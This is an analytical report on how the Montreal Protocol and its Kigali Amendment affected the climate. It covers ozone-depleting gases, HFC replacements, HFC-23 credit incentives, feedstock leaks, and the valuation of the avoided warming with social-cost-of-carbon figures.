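| Gas | Direct forcing (watts per square metre) | Lifetime used (years) | Removed by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 0.177 | 102 | 0.051 |
| CFC-11 | 0.062 | 52 | 0.030 |
| Other CFCs | 0.031 | 100 | 0.009 |
| HCFCs | 0.061 | 12 | 0.058 |
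| Total | 0.331 | | about 0.15 |

Solvents and halons could add at most another 0.015. The real reduction will be smaller because old equipment still leaks and some countries may use HCFCs until 2040. Ozone recovery could therefore cancel or even outweigh the whole benefit of falling ODSs up to 2050.

That conclusion depends on the larger estimate of ozone's effect. Collins and colleagues' figures imply that the ozone layer regains about 40 per cent of its loss by 2050. If the whole loss has a cooling effect of only about 0.2 watts per square metre, as Friedel and colleagues' results suggest, this recovery would add about 0.08 watts per square metre of warming. Falling ODSs would then still produce some net cooling by mid-century, though Friedel and colleagues regard the future balance as uncertain.

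The long-run effect is easier to predict. Once the ODSs have gone and the ozone they destroyed has returned, the warming from ODSs and the cooling from ozone loss will both be zero, ignoring ozone changes from other causes. The total change in forcing between now and then must therefore be equal and opposite to today's net forcing, so if ODSs have a net warming effect today, their disappearance must eventually cool the climate. Much of the cooling will come after 2050, because most of the net warming comes from CFC-12, which lasts for a century, while several of the strongest ozone destroyers disappear sooner.

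### The warming that the treaty avoided

None of these estimates directly measures the treaty's benefit. The 0.11 to 0.14°C that Friedel and colleagues attribute to ODSs is warming that happened, much of it from gases released before 1987. They conclude that the phase-out has already prevented considerable warming. Their results support the claim that it prevented some, since more of the same gases would have caused more warming, but the amount depends on how far emissions would have grown without the treaty.

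Western and colleagues find that the net forcing of ODSs has barely changed since 1987, with a best estimate of a rise of 0.0009 watts per square metre a year. CFCs have declined, but so have the halons and solvents that cool the planet, while HCFCs have increased. Level forcing is still a climate benefit if it would otherwise have risen, and Western and colleagues agree that the controls prevented a large increase in warming from CFCs. They add that the usual estimates of the benefit would probably be smaller if all the indirect effects were included.

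Without the treaty, the ozone layer would be much thinner than it is today, which by itself would make the climate cooler. Comparing the climate with and without the treaty in the same year counts this effect once. An analyst who deducts the effect from the treaty's climate benefit and then also deducts the warming from ozone recovery would count some of the same ozone twice.

The dispute's effect on the 2010 figures can be estimated roughly from Velders and colleagues' scenario without the treaty, in which the direct forcing of ODSs that year is 1.9 to 2 times the baseline. If the indirect effects had grown in proportion, the treaty would have avoided about as much net forcing as ODSs were actually causing.

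| Basis for the indirect effects | Net forcing of past ODSs | Net forcing avoided in 2010, before subtracting HFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Velders and colleagues | about 0.26 | 0.22–0.27 |
| Friedel and colleagues | about 0.20 | 0.18–0.21 |
| Friedel and colleagues, less 0.06 for methane | about 0.14 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Western and colleagues | 0.11 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Collins and colleagues | about 0 | about 0 |

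In the middle rows, which are the most plausible, the benefit in 2010 is roughly half to three quarters of the 2007 estimate. The last row would leave almost no benefit by then. Collins and colleagues warn against reading their result this way. With far more ODSs in the air, ozone loss might have followed a different pattern, and their proportional method would then fail.

Their warning applies more to later decades than to 2010, when ODSs would only have doubled without the treaty. Velders and colleagues assumed that each additional tonne of ODSs would destroy less ozone than the one before, and WMO's assessments have long treated ozone loss near the poles as having reached its limit around 1990. Collins and colleagues found no clear sign of such a limit in the models, although the simulated ozone varies enough from year to year that it could hide one. If there is a limit, the treaty's benefit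 in 2010 was larger than the table suggests.

The case for only partial cancellation is stronger by mid-century, because the atmosphere has a limited amount of ozone to lose, whereas the direct warming keeps growing as ODSs accumulate. In Goyal and colleagues' simulation of 2050, ozone loss offsets only 0.3°C of the 1.4°C of warming from CFCs. The doubling that Collins and colleagues found does not apply to that figure, because Goyal and colleagues put the ozone loss into a full climate model that calculated stratospheric temperatures. But the simulation used the same methane concentrations with and without the treaty. Much stronger ultraviolet light without the treaty would have removed some of that methane, so the simulation's estimate of 1.0°C of avoided warming is probably somewhat too high.

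## Replacement gases and the Kigali Amendment

The Montreal Protocol also had a harmful side effect on the climate, because it created most of the market for HFCs. Industry made very little of these gases when governments signed the treaty. By 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's briefing *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The treaty's members agreed in 2016 to cut HFCs as well. World use has since peaked, but the cuts run until 2047 and some of the newest replacements cause problems of their own.

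### From CFCs to HFCs

HCFCs resemble CFCs but contain hydrogen, which reacts with hydroxyl, the same molecule that breaks down methane. Most HCFC molecules therefore break down in the lower atmosphere, and little of their chlorine reaches the ozone layer. HFCs contain no chlorine. Both families still absorb infrared strongly because of their carbon-fluorine bonds.

Tonne for tonne, the switch from CFCs to HFCs helped the climate. HFC-134a has less than an eighth of the GWP of CFC-12, so a factory that replaced CFC-12 with the same weight of HFC-134a cut its CO2-equivalent use by 88 per cent. HFCs did harm only compared with substitutes that hardly warm the climate, and that harm grew with the quantity used. When use grows by 10 to 15 per cent a year, it doubles every five to seven years.

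The harm stayed small for the first two decades because about 80 per cent of the avoided ODS use needed no fluorocarbon replacement. A spray can needs only a gas at the right pressure, so butane or propane can replace the CFC, and a hand pump can replace the gas altogether. Electronics makers had used CFC-113 to wash residue off circuit boards, but found they could wash with water or use solder that left no residue. Foam makers switched to pentane and carbon dioxide. Owners of halon fire systems stopped releasing the gas in routine tests, and repair workers began to collect refrigerant they had previously let escape.

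Refrigerants were harder to replace because they have to boil at a suitable temperature and circulate for years without attacking metal or oil. In a car or a large building, they should also be neither flammable nor toxic. HCFCs and HFCs met these conditions and worked in existing equipment with few changes. Even so, most European makers of household refrigerators moved to isobutane, which is flammable but safe in the small amount a refrigerator needs. The size of the climate side effect thus depended largely on how many uses had an easy alternative, which the treaty's negotiators did not control.

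### HFC-23 and the carbon credits

HFC-23 is a by-product of making HCFC-22. Factories make HCFC-22 by reacting chloroform with hydrogen fluoride, which replaces two of chloroform's three chlorine atoms with fluorine. In a small share of the molecules, fluorine replaces the third chlorine atom too, producing HFC-23. The HFC-23 typically amounts to 1.5 to 4 per cent of the HCFC-22 by weight, depending on how the operators run the plant. It has few uses, so factories released it into the air, where it lasts for more than two centuries. Its GWP is about 14,600.

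The Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism offered a remedy. A factory in a developing country could burn its HFC-23 and earn one credit for each tonne of CO2-equivalent destroyed. It could then sell the credits to companies and governments in countries with targets. Kyoto's rules used a GWP of 11,700 for HFC-23 and let a factory claim for waste of up to 3 per cent, so each tonne of HCFC-22 could bring:

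1 × 0.03 × 11,700 = 351 credits

At €10 a credit, that is about €3,500, while burning the gas cost well under €1 per credit. In *Is the global carbon market working?*, Michael Wara (2007) calculated that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the HCFC-22. He put the total bill for these projects at about €4.7 billion, for work that should have cost less than €100 million.

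Prices like these gave factories a reason to make more waste HFC-23. To counter this, the officials who ran the mechanism limited how much HCFC-22 production and how much HFC-23 each factory could claim for, and they excluded new factories. The limits reduced the incentive but did not remove it, because a factory operating below them could still gain by producing more HFC-23. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), Lambert Schneider found in monitoring data that two plants produced less HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22 in periods when they could not earn credits for it.

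Two plants out of 19 registered projects are weak evidence, and operators can have technical reasons for a change in the waste rate. The evidence is much stronger in Russia, where factories earned credits under a separate Kyoto scheme with weaker limits. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, found that every project destroying HFC-23 or SF6 raised its waste output to unprecedented levels once it could earn more credits by producing more waste.

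The damage came from the credits, because each one allowed its buyer to emit another tonne of carbon dioxide. The gas that factories made and then burned did not itself warm the planet. The payments may also have worked against the ozone treaty by making HCFC-22 more profitable while governments were trying to phase it out. But the factories did destroy a lot of HFC-23 that they would otherwise have released. Grants for the burners and a legal duty to run them would have achieved that far more cheaply.

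The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting these credits in 2013. After that, factories that had depended on the credits had little reason to keep burning the gas unless their governments required it.

### The faster HCFC phase-out and the HFC forecasts

In September 2007 the treaty's members brought forward the end of HCFCs by ten years. Developed countries had to stop nearly all use by 2020 and developing countries by 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment in the decade after each date. Developing countries also had to freeze their use in 2013, three years earlier than planned.

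This helped the ozone layer, but its effect on the climate depended on which gases replaced the HCFCs. Replacing HCFC-22 with a blend of HFCs of similar GWP would bring almost no climate benefit. The members therefore encouraged substitutes that did less harm to the climate and asked the Multilateral Fund to favour projects that used them, but they set no limit on HFCs.

WMO (2022) credits Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at the chemical company DuPont, with first describing the importance of future HFC emissions. He co-wrote the 2007 comparison with Kyoto and its sequel, *The large contribution of projected HFC emissions to future climate forcing* (2009). In the sequel, Velders, Fahey and colleagues projected demand for cooling and foam in each region, assuming that developing countries would replace their HCFCs much as rich countries had. They projected that HFC emissions would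 reach 5.5 to 8.8 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year by 2050, or 9 to 19 per cent of projected carbon dioxide emissions.

Later projections were lower. Velders and colleagues revised theirs in 2015 and again in 2022. The 2022 paper, *Projections of hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) emissions and the resulting global warming*, found that emissions in 2017–2019 had been about 20 per cent below the 2015 forecast. Industry was using less HFC-143a, an especially strong greenhouse gas, than the researchers had expected.

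| Year of projection | Controls assumed | HFC emissions in 2050 (billion tonnes CO2-eq a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | None | 5.5–8.8 |
| 2015 | None beyond those then in force | 4.0–5.3 |
| 2022 | National rules only | 1.9–3.6 |
| 2022 | National rules and the Kigali Amendment | 0.9–1.0 |

The 2009 projection now looks too high, but it helped prompt action on HFCs. Small island states, Canada, Mexico and the United States proposed that year to bring HFCs under the ozone treaty, and negotiations took seven years.

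### What the members agreed at Kigali

HFCs do not deplete ozone, so some governments argued that they belonged under the climate treaties. The Ozone Secretariat gives a legal and a practical reason for covering them under the Montreal Protocol. The protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, obliges countries to protect health and the environment from harmful effects, including changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. The protocol also suited HFCs better than a treaty that limits emissions, because it limits what factories make and countries use, and a few producers are easier to supervise than millions of leaking air conditioners.

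The schedule divides countries into four groups. Cuts are relative to a base level that differs between the groups.

| Countries | First limit | Later cuts | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian countries | 5% cut in 2020 | 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
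| Most developing countries, including China | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

The baseline for most developing countries is their average HFC use in 2020–2022 plus 65 per cent of their earlier HCFC baseline. The addition leaves room for the HFCs that will replace the last HCFCs. Countries that used more HFCs in the reference years got a permanently higher limit, which gave them an incentive to increase their use in those years. The carbon credits created the same kind of incentive, but a much stronger one.

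Kigali counts gases differently from the 1987 controls. Each country multiplies its tonnes of each HFC by the gas's GWP, where the original treaty used ozone depletion potential:

calculated level = Σ (tonnes of HFC × GWP)

Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes a year of R-410A, a common air-conditioning blend that is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125. The amendment assigns these gases GWPs of 675 and 3,500, so the blend counts as 208,750 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. If the country's manufacturers switch to 100 tonnes of pure HFC-32, the total falls to 67,500, a cut of 68 per cent with no loss of cooling. Under this formula, unlike the 1987 one, countries get direct credit for choosing the weaker greenhouse gas.

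By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. The Ozone Secretariat reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. But the early targets were the easiest to meet, and emissions fall later than use does.

### How much warming Kigali avoids

In its 2022 assessment, WMO estimated that compliance with the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, excluding HFC-23. The University of York's *10 Years of Kigali* (2026) gives a slightly lower updated estimate of up to 0.4°C and reproduces the chart behind it from WMO's 2026 assessment. York's Lucy Carpenter is one of the assessment's four co-chairs.

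The chart compares a future in which every country complies with Kigali "and other control measures" with one that has no past or future controls on HFCs. The 0.4°C is therefore the most warming that all HFC rules together could avoid, including national ones such as the European Union's, which began a decade before Kigali.

The 2022 projections by Velders and colleagues make it possible to separate the two. HFCs would add 0.28 to 0.44°C by 2100 without any controls, 0.14 to 0.31°C with national rules alone, and about 0.04°C with Kigali as well. Subtraction gives the amendment's own share:

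(0.14 to 0.31) − 0.04 = 0.10 to 0.27°C

This range probably understates Kigali's effect a little, since some governments and companies acted early in expectation of a global agreement. A fair figure lies between this range and the full 0.24 to 0.40°C.

The Montreal Protocol as a whole has a different baseline. Without the treaty, industry would have kept using CFCs and had little reason to adopt HFCs, so there would have been no HFC problem.

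| Compared with a world that has | HFC warming avoided by 2100 |
|---|---|
| No controls on HFCs | up to 0.4°C |
| National rules but no Kigali Amendment | 0.10–0.27°C |
| No Montreal Protocol at all | None; the remaining HFCs add about 0.04°C |

An analyst who adds Kigali's 0.4°C to the warming avoided by phasing out CFCs therefore credits the treaty with removing a problem it caused. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), by the campaign group IGSD, could lead readers to make this mistake. IGSD claims that the treaty will avoid 2.5°C of warming by 2100, with 1.7°C from fluorinated gases and 0.85°C from protecting plants, and that the HFC phase-down "on its own" avoids up to 0.5°C. The first three numbers match those of Young and colleagues, who calculated them by assuming that CFCs would otherwise have kept growing for a century. Their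 total does not include HFC cuts, which should not be added to it.

Two of the Ozone Secretariat's figures on Kigali seem inconsistent, probably because they come from different projections. The Secretariat projects that without the amendment, annual HFC emissions would have risen from 1.45 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. It also credits the amendment with preventing more than 80 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050. But if emissions grew at a constant percentage rate between those two levels, they would total only about 78 billion tonnes over the thirty years, so even ending all HFC emissions in 2020 would have prevented less than 80 billion.

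The Secretariat also often cites a benefit of about 1°C. According to its overview of the amendment, this figure includes the effect of making cooling equipment more efficient, since most of the sector's emissions come from generating the electricity it uses. Kigali encourages efficiency but does not require it, so the extra half degree depends on other policies.

### HFC-23 that nobody reports

The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy HFC-23 from their factories as far as practicable. Countries report destroying nearly all of it, but WMO found in 2022 that global emissions were as much as eight times larger than expected from those reports.

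Scientists can calculate global HFC-23 emissions from measurements of the atmosphere because the gas lasts so long. They measure how fast its concentration rises and allow for the small amount that breaks down. Kieran Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, estimated emissions of 15,900 tonnes for 2018, the highest annual figure up to then. At a GWP of 14,600, that is about 0.23 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, around a quarter of the emissions expected from all other HFCs in 2050 under Kigali.

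Global measurements show that some reports are wrong, but not which ones. Some factories may be releasing gas that they claim to burn, others may be producing more than they declare, and some of the gas may come from sources that nobody has counted. To find out, scientists need monitoring stations close to the factories.

The members discussed the gap at their meeting in November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to voluntarily share emissions estimates based on measurements, and asked their scientific panel for more analysis. They discussed financing, data-sharing and liability for new monitoring stations in the regions that lack them, but could not agree on how to run the stations. This was a weak response to a gap that had been public for six years.

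### Leaks from chemical feedstock

The treaty does not limit ODSs that factories use as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. Its members exempted feedstock because experts in the 1990s expected only about 0.5 per cent of it to leak and production to fall. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, show that both expectations were wrong. Feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and 3.6 per cent typically leaks: 2.5 per cent in production, 0.5 in transport and 0.6 in conversion to the final product.

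Carbon tetrachloride provided the first evidence that leakage could exceed 0.5 per cent. After the ban on its other uses in 2010, emissions stayed at tens of thousands of tonnes a year, far more than leakage at that rate and the other known sources could explain. Researchers eventually concluded that about 4.3 per cent was escaping.

Reimann and colleagues then projected emissions with leaks at today's rates and at 0.5 per cent. In their projections, chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes return to their 1980 level in 2066 at the lower rate and in 2073 at today's rates, a delay of 7 years (range 6 to 11). Leaks at today's rates also add about 0.3 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2050, equal to 0.8 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2024.

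The ozone result is fairly solid for the next decade or two, but after that it depends on guesses about demand for plastics and refrigerants. The climate result counts only direct warming. Collins and colleagues estimate that carbon tetrachloride, one of the two largest contributors to that warming, has a net cooling effect when the ozone it destroys is included. The net warming from feedstock leaks is therefore likely to be smaller than the estimate of 0.3 billion tonnes.

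The Kigali Amendment reduces the feedstock that factories need for HFCs. But the main fluorinated substitutes for HFCs are hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), and factories make several of them from carbon tetrachloride. Demand for HFOs is the main reason carbon tetrachloride use has been growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year. A measure that members took purely for the climate is thus doing some damage to the ozone layer, the reverse of what happened with HFCs.

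This problem should be easier to fix than HFC-23. Reimann and colleagues point out that the treaty's experts considered 0.5 per cent achievable in well-run plants, and the members could set that as a standard without banning any product.

### Trifluoroacetic acid

HFOs barely warm the climate because they contain a double bond that hydroxyl reacts with quickly. HFO-1234yf, which replaced HFC-134a in most new cars, lasts less than two weeks in the air. But nearly every molecule of it turns into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which rain carries into rivers, lakes and soil. Only about 7 to 20 per cent of HFC-134a molecules form TFA, so HFO-1234yf produces roughly 5 to 14 times as much per molecule, and much sooner.

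Almost nothing in nature breaks TFA down, so it accumulates. It comes from some pesticides and medicines as well as refrigerants. Available evidence suggests that it has low toxicity at current environmental concentrations. The dispute is about how much weight to give its persistence, because if TFA later turns out to be harmful, nobody will be able to remove it from the world's water. In 2025 German authorities proposed that the European Union classify it as toxic to reproduction, based on animal tests at doses far above those people receive.

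Governments can avoid most of this risk, because ammonia, propane and carbon dioxide also work as refrigerants and produce no TFA. But ammonia is poisonous, propane is flammable, and carbon dioxide needs high pressure. Research on TFA's toxicity is still incomplete, so it is too early to say whether TFA is a serious side effect of the ozone treaty, or to equate it with the warming from HFCs.

### How the members were able to correct the treaty

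The members could act on HFCs because they already had most of what they needed. Scientists can measure the gases in air samples, so they can check national reports without relying on the countries that write them. This method has already worked for CFC-11. According to WMO, stations detected unexpected emissions, scientists traced at least half of them to one region, governments responded, and emissions fell substantially. The method is limited where stations are missing, as with HFC-23.

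Article 6 requires reviews at least every four years, so new problems reach governments on a fixed timetable, whether or not anyone is campaigning about them. The reviews work less well on matters the treaty exempts. Better estimates took decades to replace the 0.5 per cent assumption about feedstock, even though countries had to report feedstock production every year.

Members can also change the treaty's rules in two ways. They can adjust the schedule for a chemical it already covers, which binds every country without a new ratification. The faster HCFC phase-out of 2007 was an adjustment and applied to everyone within months. Adding a new family of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Kigali therefore took much longer, and 23 parties had still not ratified it ten years later.

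Money made the later cuts acceptable to developing countries. The Multilateral Fund has approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 of them, at a cost of $174.5 million. It now has to pay for ending HCFCs and reducing HFCs at the same time. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that, before the November 2026 meeting, the treaty's technology and economics panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23 to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. The members agreed on $695 million, which is 41 to 57 per cent of that. The Ozone Secretariat calls the sum adequate. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had argued in July that even funding at the lower estimates would leave countries unprepared, because the 30 per cent cut due in 2035 will be much harder than the 10 per cent cut due in 2029. EIA wants faster cuts than the treaty requires, but its point about timing is reasonable, since factories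 need years to change their production lines.

The availability of substitutes was probably the main reason governments agreed to phase down HFCs. Scientists measure carbon dioxide just as well as HFCs, and the climate treaties also have regular assessments and funds, yet governments have reached no comparable agreement on fossil fuels. Phasing down HFCs required a fairly small industry to change products again, and substitutes already existed for many uses.

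Even in these favourable conditions, the correction was slow. The members took up the overlap between ozone and climate policy in 1998 and agreed on HFC limits in 2016. World HFC use peaked in 2023. The last group of countries is due to make its final cut in 2047, sixty years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which brought HFCs into wide use.

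## Putting a money value on the climate side effect

The main official valuations of the Montreal Protocol left out nearly all of its climate benefit. A 1988 US study counted only the damage that higher seas would do to American ports, and a 1997 global study for the Canadian government counted no climate benefit. At the values US agencies later put on a tonne of carbon dioxide, the emissions avoided in 2010 alone would be worth between $0.5 trillion and $2.4 trillion. More cautious assumptions reduce that to perhaps $0.1 to $0.8 trillion, which is still far more than either study counted.

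### What the US study counted

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) weighed the costs and benefits of the rule that put the treaty into American law. It compared a future without controls with seven sets of controls. One closely followed the treaty, with a 50 per cent cut in CFCs and a freeze on halons. The study counted benefits to people in the United States born before 2075, using a discount rate of 2 per cent a year.

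| Benefit of the treaty-like controls | Value (billion 1985 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Deaths from skin cancer avoided | 3,440 |
| Cases of skin cancer and cataracts avoided | 77 |
| Less damage to crops, fish and plastics | 53 |
| Less damage to ports from rising seas | 4.9 |
| Total | 3,575 |

The controls would cost $21 billion. Skin cancer deaths made up 96 per cent of the benefits, and ports about 0.1 per cent.

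To get the ports figure, EPA estimated that the treaty would reduce sea-level rise by 2075 from 99.6 to 87.0 centimetres. It then used a study of Charleston and Galveston to calculate the damage per ton of cargo, and applied that rate to other major ports. With the treaty, estimated total damage fell from $55.1 billion to $50.2 billion. EPA admitted that the technique was crude, and the estimate left out flooded wetlands, eroded beaches and salt in groundwater.

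The same document forecasts 6.0°C of equilibrium warming without controls and 4.4°C with the treaty. This is the warming the world would eventually reach if greenhouse gases stayed at their 2075 levels, so the warming by 2075 would be smaller. EPA put a money value on the avoided 1.6°C only through its effect on ports, and listed "temperature rise" among the benefits it had not quantified. The unquantified costs included unknown environmental hazards from the chemicals that would replace CFCs, and HFCs turned out to fit that description.

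Other economic work of the time also concentrated on health. In May 1987, Moore drafted a paragraph on costs and benefits for the White House on behalf of the Council of Economic Advisers (*Ozone Background Paper*, 1987). Its lower estimate of the benefits started from about 992,900 avoided deaths. *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (DeCanio, 2003) finds that economic arguments significantly influenced the US decision to lead the international effort. If so, the most persuasive of them was probably the value of preventing skin cancer.

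Leaving out climate did not change the conclusion that the treaty was worthwhile, because the benefits were already 170 times the costs. But it could have affected the choice of how strict to make the controls. EPA also considered a deeper US cut of 80 per cent, which would avoid another 0.1°C of warming and cost another $3 billion. The extra climate benefit was counted as $0.2 billion of avoided port damage. The health benefits still easily justified the deeper cut, but they might not have justified a similar cut in a chemical that did less harm to ozone.

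### The global study of 1997

For the Montreal Protocol's tenth anniversary, Environment Canada commissioned an estimate of the treaty's worldwide benefits and costs. The resulting paper, *Avantages et coûts mondiaux du Protocole de Montréal* (Smith, Vodden and colleagues, 1997), covers the years 1987 to 2060. Smith and Vodden had already used a model of health effects to value the treaty for Canada alone in *Global Environmental Policy* (1989).

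This time they reported health benefits as numbers of cases, including 333,500 fewer deaths from skin cancer, rather than in dollars. The other benefits came to $459 billion: $238 billion for fisheries, $191 billion for crops and $30 billion for materials. Costs were $235 billion. They left the benefit of limiting climate change out of the total because, they wrote, nobody could yet quantify it.

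The other benefits were hardly more certain. Smith and colleagues took the EPA's 1992 estimates for the United States and divided each by the American share of world production. The United States caught 6 per cent of the world's fish, for example, so a US benefit of $14.3 billion became a world benefit of about $238 billion. They warned that this figure was probably an upper limit, because newer research had found less harm to the plankton that fish depend on.

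Without fisheries, the monetary benefits would have been $221 billion, slightly less than the costs. A climate estimate could therefore have changed whether the monetary benefits exceeded the costs, although the health benefits would still have made the treaty worthwhile. Economists had been publishing estimates of the damage from carbon dioxide since the early 1990s, so even a wide range would have been more informative than no estimate.

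### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide, in today's money. Economists estimate it with an integrated assessment model, which combines simple models of the climate and the economy. They run the model once with a forecast of population, income and emissions, and add up the damage from warming, such as lost harvests, flooded property and deaths from heat. Then they add one tonne of carbon dioxide in a chosen year and run the model again. The value is the difference in damage between the two runs, discounted to the year of the emission:

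social cost = Σ (D′ₜ − Dₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Dₜ is the damage t years after the emission in the first run, D′ₜ is the damage with the extra tonne, and r is the discount rate.

The discount rate matters so much because carbon dioxide causes damage for centuries. At 2 per cent, $100 of damage a hundred years from now counts as $13.80 today. At 3 per cent it counts as $5.20, and at 5 per cent, the rate Smith and colleagues used for the other benefits, it counts as 76 cents. Economists disagree about the right rate partly for ethical reasons, because the rate determines how much weight the present generation gives to later ones.

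US agencies have used very different values for a tonne of carbon dioxide. The interim figure adopted in 2021 was $51, at a discount rate of 3 per cent. EPA's 2023 estimate was $190, using a 2 per cent rate and newer evidence on damages. EPA's method gives $120 at 2.5 per cent and $340 at 1.5 per cent. All of these figures are for a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars.

### Why each gas needs its own value

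Multiplying a gas's CO2-equivalent by the social cost of carbon is a convenient way to estimate its climate damage, but the result can be quite wrong. The 100-year global warming potential (GWP) used to calculate the CO2-equivalent gives warming in year 90 the same weight as warming in year 1 and excludes everything after year 100, whereas the social cost of carbon discounts later damage and has no cut-off at year 100. Two gases with the same CO2-equivalent can therefore do different amounts of damage, depending on when their warming occurs.

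A simplified calculation shows the size of the error. Suppose that each unit of forcing does the same damage whenever it occurs, and that a gas decays at a steady rate with lifetime τ. The share of its hundred-year forcing that remains after discounting is:

share = ∫₀¹⁰⁰ e^(−t/τ) e^(−rt) dt ÷ ∫₀¹⁰⁰ e^(−t/τ) dt

With r at 3 per cent, and the standard decay curve for carbon dioxide, which does not have a single lifetime:

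| Gas | Lifetime (years) | Share left after discounting | Relative to carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | no single value | 37% | 1.0 |
| CFC-12 | 102 | 39% | 1.0 |
| CFC-11 | 52 | 45% | 1.2 |
| HFC-134a | 14 | 70% | 1.9 |

Converting by GWP works well for CFC-12, whose forcing has much the same timing as carbon dioxide's. It undervalues HFC-134a by almost half, because that gas causes most of its warming in the first two decades. The gap would be different in a full model, because damage per degree usually grows with the economy, which partly offsets discounting and makes later warming count for more.

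*The Social Costs of Hydrofluorocarbons and the Large Climate Benefits* (Tan, Rennels and Parthum, 2024) estimated values for HFCs directly, by adding each gas to integrated assessment models in place of carbon dioxide. It produced one set of values with the US government's method of the time and another with newer climate science and economics. It found that conversion by GWP did not approximate either set well.

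Using their values, they estimate that the Kigali Amendment will bring $37 trillion of climate benefits over its lifetime, in 2020 dollars. A faster phase-down would raise this to $41 trillion. Both totals depend heavily on how much HFC the world would have used without the amendment, and forecasters have lowered that projection several times since 2009. The $4 trillion difference is useful because it estimates what governments would gain by tightening the schedule, which they can still change.

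### The benefit in one year

Velders and colleagues estimated that the treaty avoided 9.7 to 12.5 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2010, after deductions for lost ozone and for HFCs. A low value of $50 and a high value of $190 give:

low: 9.7 billion × $50 = $485 billion

high: 12.5 billion × $190 = $2,375 billion

The result is the damage that one year's avoided emissions would have caused over all later years. It is too high in one respect, because a tonne emitted in 2010 does less damage than one emitted in 2020, when the world was warmer and richer. If the damage per tonne grows by 2 per cent a year, the figures should be about 18 per cent lower.

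Other assumptions change the result much more:

| Assumption about 2010 | Tonnes avoided (billion) | Value at $50 (billion dollars) | Value at $190 (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velders and colleagues' estimate | 9.7–12.5 | 485–625 | 1,840–2,380 |
| Greater cooling from lost ozone | 4.9–9.4 | 240–470 | 920–1,780 |
| Emissions stay at their 1988 level without the treaty | 5.5 | 275 | 1,045 |
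| Emissions fall to half their 1988 level without the treaty | 1.7 | 85 | 325 |

In the second row, the emissions benefit is between half and three quarters of the 2007 figure. This assumes that newer estimates of ozone's effect reduce the benefit by the same proportion as they reduce the forcing avoided. If lost ozone had completely cancelled the warming from ODSs, as some researchers think possible, the benefit in 2010 would be close to zero at any carbon value.

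Among the more plausible choices, the value of a tonne matters most, changing the result by a factor of 3.8. The choice between growth of 2 and 3 per cent a year changes it by a factor of only 1.3. Assuming level emissions instead of growth roughly halves the result, and using the newer ozone estimates may do the same. Making both of these changes gives about 2.8 to 4.1 billion tonnes, worth $140 billion to $780 billion. That range is easier to defend than the larger one because it does not depend on decades of uninterrupted growth or on an old estimate of ozone's effect.

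A national government might count only the damage within its own borders. US agencies did so between 2017 and 2021, using values of roughly $1 to $7 a tonne. At those values, the tonnes estimated by Velders and colleagues would be worth only $10 billion to $88 billion. This approach suits a global treaty badly because each country gains from the cuts the others make, and a country that ignores the damage it does abroad gives the others a reason to do the same.

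### Where analysts can count a benefit twice

The social cost of carbon already includes damage from rising seas, so an analyst who adds it to EPA's 1988 total should take out the $4.9 billion for ports. EPA's crop benefits can stay because they come from less ultraviolet light and less ground-level ozone, while the crop losses in the social cost of carbon come from warming.

The $37 trillion benefit from the Kigali Amendment is a bigger problem. It belongs in a valuation of the amendment alone, because that valuation starts from a world that already uses HFCs. The treaty as a whole created most of the demand for HFCs, so a valuation of the whole treaty should leave out the $37 trillion and subtract the damage from the HFCs that remain.

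Burning HFC-23 for carbon credits raises a similar difficulty. It counts as a reduction in the records of HFC emissions, but the credits allowed the companies that bought them to emit more carbon dioxide, which offset the gain.

### Whether side effects should count

A cost-benefit analysis should count a treaty's side effects because it is supposed to measure how much better or worse off people will be, and people are better off with less warming whether or not the treaty's negotiators intended it. Leaving an effect out of the analysis amounts to giving it a value of zero.

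Critics object that counting co-benefits can justify a rule that its stated aim would not justify. Their usual example is EPA's 2011 limit on mercury from power plants. EPA expected the rule to cost $9.6 billion a year and could put a value of only $4 million to $6 million on the reduction in mercury. The total benefits were $37 billion to $90 billion, nearly all from lower emissions of fine particles, which the same equipment removed. In 2020 EPA decided that co-benefits could not justify the rule, and in 2023 it reversed that decision.

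Part of the objection is that if a legislature lets an agency regulate mercury, the agency should not use that power to run a policy on particles. That is a reasonable limit on an agency's legal authority, but it doesn't make the co-benefits any less real.

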